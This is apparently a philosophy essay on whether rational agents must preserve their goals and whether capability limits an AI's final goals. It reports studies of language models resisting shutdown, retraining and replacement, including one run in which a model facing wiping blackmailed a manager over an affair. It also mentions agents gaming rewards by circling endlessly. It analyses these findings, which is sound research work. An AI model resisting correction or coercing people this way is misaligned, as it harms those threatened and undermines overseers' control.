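Miller and colleagues hold that a rational agent should change its goal if and only if it expects the change to serve that goal. Southan and colleagues disagree. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The argument for goal-content integrity can appeal only to means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents with any final goal, however pointless. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it isn't a failure to take the means to any of the agent's goals. This fits the reading of the instrumental principle that lets people satisfy it by giving up the end, as the terrorist could by giving up terrorism.

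A critic in the forum discussion replies with a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She knows this, but she paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so she leaves it half painted. Southan and colleagues would say that she is never irrational. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she must press the button to get one.

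The article anticipates this objection. It accepts that people shouldn't normally throw away means they will need later, but makes an exception when the means is the goal itself. By the time Marian fails to finish the wall, finishing it is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian is irrational in this way on the first day.

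I think the critic is right about Marian, who keeps her goal all day while neglecting something she knows it requires. But if she gives up the goal on the first morning, she never wants a blue wall while refusing the means to it, and means-end rationality doesn't require her to keep wanting one. Still, if a blue wall is all she wants, it is hard to see what could move her to give up that goal. So the argument shows that dropping a goal needn't be irrational, but it gives us no reason to expect a single-minded agent to do it.

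Southan accepts much of this in his replies. He says that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that the article does not predict what agents will do. He also finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals, perhaps because their designers will make them resemble humans in this respect. He disputes only the claim that instrumental rationality requires every agent to protect its goals.

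He also asks a commenter whether keeping a goal might be part of what it is to have one. If it were, we wouldn't need the paperclip calculation to explain goal preservation. The commenter accepts this for some goals but not all, which seems right. A boy can want to be a firefighter even if he knows that his older brothers both grew out of the same ambition and does nothing to stop himself growing out of it too.

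### How to tell the two explanations apart

The goal-based explanation is enough for the paperclip system, but Hannah's case seems to need the idea of identity as well. It is less clear which explanation fits present AI systems. In recent tests, some language models have argued or acted against shutdown and replacement, but those tests give only weak evidence that models act to keep their trained values.

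Researchers often measure several things at once. The scale in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), for example, gives one score for a model's efforts to maintain its operation, capabilities, values or goals. A model that resists shutdown could get the same score as one that accepts shutdown but resists retraining.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the explanations. When researchers described a model's proposed successor as a finetuned (further trained) version of the same model, resistance to the upgrade fell by 8.7 percentage points in a standard model and 16.5 points in one that reasons before answering. When they called the successor a competitor, resistance rose by 5 points. The paper concludes that models resist a break in identity. But a model might also expect a finetuned version of itself to share its goals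 and a competitor to have different ones, so the goal-based explanation predicts the same results.

To separate the explanations, researchers could vary the successor's origin and its goals independently:

| Proposed successor | Resistance if the model guards its identity | Resistance if it guards its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned version, same goals | Low | Low |
| Finetuned version, different goals | Depends on whether the goals are part of its identity | High |
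| Competitor, same goals and equally capable | High | Low |
| Competitor, different goals | High | High |

The competitor with the same goals is the most informative case, because a model that cared only about results would have no reason to object to it. A finetuned version with different goals is less informative. Practical identities include values, so a model with such an identity might resist losing its values because they are part of who it is.

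Training examples could also explain even high resistance to the competitor. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In one training example, a model asked "Are you alive?" answers that it isn't alive biologically, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the trained models in conversations of up to eight turns, across 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. Models trained on answers like this one showed more self-preservation than models trained on answers that recommended continuation without mentioning the model's personal stake in it.

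Unfinished work and working relationships both appear in the trained models' arguments. The first suggests a concern for goals, while the second sounds more like a practical identity. Since training can supply either kind of argument, a model's stated reasons for resisting are weak evidence of why it resists. Its choices among the four successors would be better evidence, especially if its training had included no examples of models defending themselves.

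## Whether constitutive aims limit the final goals of capable AI systems

Suppose a paperclip maximizer designs better machines, bargains with suppliers and plans years ahead. Then it works out that it could double its output by diverting the river that supplies a nearby town, and that many people there would die. If every agent shares some constitutive aim, perhaps that aim limits which goals a system like this could have. But "limits" could mean any of four things:

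- No agent could have the goal.
- An agent could have it, but would be defective.
- An agent could have it, but would be less effective than agents with other goals.
- An agent could have it, but would drop it on reflection.

Only some of these would contradict Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If no agent could have the paperclip goal, and anything highly intelligent had to be an agent, then one combination of intelligence and goal that Bostrom allows would be impossible. A few such exceptions would be compatible with the thesis, because Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any combination is possible. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take these words to allow for paradoxes, such as goals that imply reducing one's own intelligence. To refute the thesis, a constitutivist would have to exclude a wide range of goals.

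The claim that the paperclip maximizer would be defective doesn't contradict the thesis. Korsgaard can call Fred the serial killer a badly constituted agent, though he may still be very good at killing. The claim that the maximizer would be less effective contradicts the thesis only if the loss is severe. If wanting paperclips made the system 5% slower, it could still divert the river.

The claim about reflection is less straightforward. The thesis allows for a system that would drop its goal if it asked whether paperclips mattered, but never asks. If very intelligent systems inevitably asked, and always dropped the goal when they did, the thesis would be true only in that such a system might want paperclips briefly. Arguments for AI risk depend on the goal lasting much longer.

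### Intelligence without full rationality

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom discusses a man, imagined by Derek Parfit, who cares about pain on every future day except Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still predict and plan flawlessly, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and such skill is enough for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom leaves open whether a fully rational person would also need some sensitivity to reasons that the man lacks.

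Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. But a system might reason very well about means and ends yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

So Korsgaard and Bostrom needn't disagree about the maximizer. She can say that it isn't fully rational, and he can agree and still worry about the river.

### The maximizer on three theories

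As with the sand counter, Korsgaard's theory applies to the paperclip maximizer only if the maximizer can step back from its goal. If it can, it has the task of making itself a unified agent, and "do whatever makes the most paperclips" is a general enough principle for it to act on.

Whether that task forbids diverting the river depends on Korsgaard's arguments about humanity and public reasons. By "humanity" she means being an animal with a reflective mind, and the maximizer isn't an animal. She would have to persuade it to value its reflective mind, and then to care about the townspeople's minds. If she succeeded, the maximizer would have a reason to leave the river alone, but it could ignore that reason and act defectively, as Allen does when he poisons his uncle.

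On Velleman's theory, the maximizer acts only if a drive towards self-understanding helps to guide what it does. A system could compute which option leads to the most paperclips and carry it out without any such drive. Diverting the river would then have more in common with the father's reflexive catch than with his deliberate one, even if it took ten years of planning. This result is surprising and gives us some reason to doubt the theory.

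Suppose, though, that the engineers give the paperclip maximizer a drive to do what makes sense to it. Because it wants only paperclips, it would still divert the river, and sparing the town would make no sense to it. Velleman thinks that people's need to make sense to one another favours morality, and the maximizer must make sense to its suppliers. But suppliers can understand a ruthless customer, and the maximizer could eventually replace them with machines.

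Katsafanas's first aim, stable approval, applies to the maximizer if it deliberates and seeks to approve of what it does. Like the sand counter, it would achieve this aim easily. His second aim, power, depends on human psychology, so we have no reason to expect it in a machine.

If the maximizer did seek power in Katsafanas's sense, it would have a reason not to turn the whole galaxy into paperclips at the press of a button, because that would leave it nothing to overcome. Values that conflict with power fail his test, so perhaps the maximizer should give up wanting as many paperclips as possible. This would be a real criticism of its final goal, but it has nothing to do with the town. A town that fought back would offer more resistance than an empty valley, so a maximizer that sought power would have a reason to prefer the town.

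| | Is the maximizer an agent? | What would it aim at besides paperclips? | Would this forbid diverting the river? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Yes, if it can step back from its goal and choose on principle | Unity, though strictly this comes from a principle rather than an aim | Only if it must value humanity and reasons are public, and it could still act badly |
| Velleman | Only if a drive towards self-understanding helps to guide it | Doing what makes sense to it | No, though it has some reason to stay intelligible to people it needs |
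| Katsafanas | Yes, if it deliberates and seeks to approve of what it does | Stable approval, and power if it shares human motivation | No, and power might even favour a town that resists |

None of these theories makes the goal impossible for an agent. Korsgaard's offers the most protection, but even it implies only that the maximizer would be a defective agent.

### Could such a clever system fail to question its goal?

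Some critics of the orthogonality thesis appeal to the nature of intelligence rather than the nature of action. As Müller and Cannon reconstruct it, the usual argument for existential risk from AI has two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, but at a higher level, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If so, it doesn't follow from the two premises that AI poses an existential risk.

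One could repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. But people can reflect on their goals, often because two goals conflict, and sometimes revise those goals on ethical grounds. Müller and Cannon say that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could do this, so we should expect a much greater intellect to be able to do it too. A defender of the thesis might say that the system would be unable to reflect on its goals, wouldn't bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them and carry on as before. Müller and Cannon answer that all of these suggestions conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

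This shows that a general intelligence *can* give up a bad goal, but we would need to know that the maximizer *will* before concluding that its goals are limited. A man raised to hate a neighbouring clan may come to see the feud as pointless, while his equally clever brother devotes his life to it. People also tend to revise one goal in the light of others, as Hannah did when her church's teaching conflicted with her love for her son. The maximizer has no other final goals to start from, so it may have no motive to change its mind, as Dung argues.

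The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that a system could be superintelligent in this sense, but they doubt that it would pose an existential risk. Programs already beat everyone at chess and Go without any information about the world beyond the board. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2021, because language models write software and answer email. Müller and Cannon do accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and losing its water would harm the town about as much whichever kind of intelligence took it.

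### Whether moral learning comes with other learning

Peter Railton, who raised the problem of bad action for constitutivists, suggests another way capability might limit goals. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton considers whether learning to respond to ethically relevant features shares a root with learning to respond to evidence, citing findings about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, among other research. If the two share a root, engineers couldn't easily make a system indifferent to ethics without also making it worse at solving problems. For example, a negotiator who never notices that she has humiliated the other side will probably misjudge what they do next.

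Railton claims only that moral abilities might develop by default along with the others, not that every superintelligence must be moral. Dung replies that the maximizer could write excellent papers about morality without caring about it at all. This is a good answer if "responding" to ethical features only means noticing them. The negotiator needs to know that she has humiliated people, but a con artist also knows this sort of thing and uses it.

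Railton might be making the stronger claim that nobody learns to notice such things well without coming to care about them. Few people develop a fine ear for music without enjoying it, and ethics could be similar. He would then be trying to meet Dung's own condition for refuting the orthogonality thesis, which is to show that a system must have particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

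Dung thinks that current AI gives some reason to expect the opposite. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. This works with more or less any reward that isn't too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to score points by moving in circles forever, and they do so with great skill, so their ability doesn't depend on having a sensible goal. But he leaves open whether engineers could use such a variety of rewards to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. That question is empirical, and an analysis of the concept of action is unlikely to settle it.

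Even a system that did revise its goals might change them for the worse. In *Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment*, Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that human-like intelligence requires the capacity to make choices that transform one's deepest values. An AI system with this capacity could reject the values its designers gave it, so nobody could guarantee that it would stay aligned with our values.

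This freedom makes any final goal less secure, whether good or bad. The maximizer might use it to give up paperclips, but a system that engineers had trained to care for patients might use it to stop caring for them. Hannah left a church that told her to shun her son, but another mother could just as freely join it. Showing that the freedom favours good goals would require an argument that reflection leads towards them, such as Korsgaard's argument that it leads to valuing humanity.

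### Judging that killing is wrong

An argument from Olle Häggström, which Dung sets out, tries to show that knowledge alone would be enough:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

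The third premise is a strong version of moral internalism, which is a view about moral judgements. It differs from internalism about reasons, which ties a person's reasons to her desires. The premises have a fair amount of support. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of those who work on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view behind the first premise. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, and 45% rejected or leaned against it.

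Many internalists hold a weaker view, for example that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the maximizer may be neither. Others say that stronger motives can override the moral one, and the maximizer's desire for paperclips could be very strong.

Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect anyone. A professor of ethics might lecture brilliantly on why cruelty is wrong and yet feel no reluctance to be cruel. Strong internalists don't usually deny this, but they say that the professor isn't really judging cruelty to be wrong, perhaps because he uses the word "wrong" only for what other people call wrong. Similarly, a superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Strong internalism would imply that the announcement wasn't a sincere moral judgement, but it wouldn't restrict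 what the system could do.

### A dangerous shmagent

Constitutivists face the same difficulty with the word "agent". If Velleman is right that nothing can act without aiming at self-understanding, and the maximizer has no such aim, then it is what Enoch calls a shmagent, and its diversion of the river is a shmaction. But the town still loses its water. Similarly, a poker website could define a player as someone who wants to win and conclude that a program without wants isn't playing, but the people at the program's table would still lose their money.

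This comparison doesn't hold for every constitutive requirement, because a system that fails some of them also lacks an ability. For example, a system that never took the means to its ends wouldn't be an agent on any of these theories, and it also wouldn't carry out a project such as diverting a river. So a constitutivist could answer the charge of mere relabelling by showing that any system without the constitutive aim also lacks some ability it would need to do serious harm.

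A system can't do much without following the instrumental principle, but that principle counts in favour of diverting the river. The system may also need some self-knowledge and some consistency over time, since it can't plan next month's production without predicting what it will do next week. These are modest versions of what Velleman and Korsgaard require of agents, and the maximizer could have both simply as means to making paperclips. Valuing humanity would protect the town, but nobody has shown that a system needs to value humanity to design a dam. To limit dangerous goals, a constitutivist has to find one aim that is both necessary for being highly capable and incompatible with doing great harm. None of the aims that Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas propose clearly meets both conditions.

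Korsgaard could fairly answer that her theory is about what agents have reason to do, and that she never set out to predict what machines will do. The theory could be true even if some very dangerous things aren't agents. It could still matter whether the maximizer is an agent in her sense, since we could then try to reason with it and blame it for what it did. But an engineer deciding whether to switch it on needs to know what would happen to the town, whether or not it is an agent.

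### Training models on a written ideal

Engineers can train a system on a description of good values instead of waiting for it to discover them by reflecting. Two related studies from June 2026 did this with constitutional AI. In this method, a language model criticises and revises draft answers using a list of written principles, and researchers then train a model on the revised answers. Developers call the list a constitution, though it has no special connection with constitutive aims.

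Both studies used a "virtuous" and a "subordinate" constitution, each based on Aristotle. The virtuous constitution directs an assistant to judge every instruction for itself instead of treating it as a command, and holds that the assistant's good consists in reasoning and acting well. The subordinate constitution, which draws on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, directs it to let humans set the final ends of its actions. A model that fully followed the subordinate constitution would resemble the clerk in Korsgaard's account of bad action, who takes his employer's will as his law.

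In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, researchers trained versions of the model Qwen3.5-35B on these ideals and gave them email accounts at simulated companies. In one test, the company had made a decision that affected the model, such as replacing it or requiring approval for its actions. In the other, managers ordered the model to authorise something that the company's own expert had judged unlawful or unsafe, such as releasing contaminated food. The researchers also tested a control trained only to be helpful, and a version trained only on an instruction to be virtuous, worded in several ways, with no detailed articles.

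| Training | Acted against decisions about itself | Authorised the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 54.3% | 17.5% |
| Virtuous, ten articles | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| Virtuous, bare instruction | 43.7% | 8.7% |
| Subordinate | 29.3% | 63.0% |

The study concludes that subordinate models interfere less with what people decide about them but are easier to misuse. This seems right as a comparison between the two ideals, but the control complicates the claim that virtue is risky, since it acted against people's decisions slightly more often than either virtuous model. In a further test, a simulated colleague pressed the model over several turns to give up something such as computing power or independence. Here the model trained on the ten articles did hold out more than the control, scoring 5.95 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.83 for the control and 3.85 for the subordinate model.

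The ten articles tell the model to judge instructions and not simply obey them, so some of its resistance may just reflect what the researchers wrote. The model trained on the bare instruction is better evidence about virtue itself. It refused harmful orders about as often as the model trained on the articles, and it resisted decisions less.

The first test also counted very different things as acting against a decision, from a polite request to reconsider to a threat. In one run, the model trained on the ten articles learned that a manager was going to wipe it at five o'clock, found evidence in the company's email that he was having an affair, and sent him an anonymous threat to expose it. Its instructions for that run had told it to put business results above ethical constraints, and it reasoned that the company would lose a valuable asset if it were wiped. Müller and Cannon had asked how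 a chess program could even begin to consider anything outside its board. This model only needed access to email to start considering things beyond its assigned work.

The same ideal can also have quite different effects on different models. Virtuous training protected people much less when the researchers repeated the tests with Mistral-Large. The virtuous version authorised the harmful act in 63.3% of runs, compared with 78.2% for the control and 82.9% for the subordinate version.

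These tests reveal little about final goals. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* notes that its measure of existential risk doesn't directly show what ultimate goals such systems would have. The other study, *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), comes a little closer, because it asked models which ethical views they would endorse. The researchers began with a small model, Mistral-7B, which they had trained only to be helpful and which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of a standard set of dangerous requests. They then trained copies on four constitutions: the virtuous and subordinate ones, plus a Kantian and a consequentialist one. Harmful answers fell to 4.4% for the virtuous copy, 6.3% for the Kantian, 7.8% for the consequentialist and 15.8% for the subordinate.

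The copies also came to express different views, although the researchers had trained them on requests for dangerous help, not on questions about ethical theory. Before this training, the model took the utilitarian side on 61% of the relevant statements and the Kantian side on 63%. The consequentialist copy took the utilitarian side on 82% and the Kantian side on only 13%. The other two ideals are harder to assess. The model already agreed with virtue ethics on 93% of the statements about it, so virtuous training could hardly raise that figure. The subordinate copy mostly hedged and endorsed deference to authority less often than the original model had.

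Del Pinal and colleagues also trained some copies of the model on only one kind of request. They trained one copy on Kantian answers to requests for help with illegal acts, but on no requests for misinformation. When they later asked it for misinformation, it gave harmful answers 15.2% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the original model.

This result links one ethical topic with another. Railton might take it as a sign that systems learn ethical responses together, but he needs a link between ethics and general competence. Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In the earlier experiments that inspired the study, training a model to misbehave on a narrow task made it misbehave much more widely.

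The results fit Dung's suggestion that training can fix a system's goals independently of its reasoning, since copies of one model ended up expressing rival ethical views. But the results are weak evidence for the orthogonality thesis, because the model was small and none of the four constitutions described an evil ideal. A better test would be to train increasingly capable models on an evil ideal, such as the code of Cohen's Mafioso, and then give each of them time to reflect on it. If the more capable models gave up the code more often, without any training that favoured doing so, that would be some evidence that capability limits final goals.
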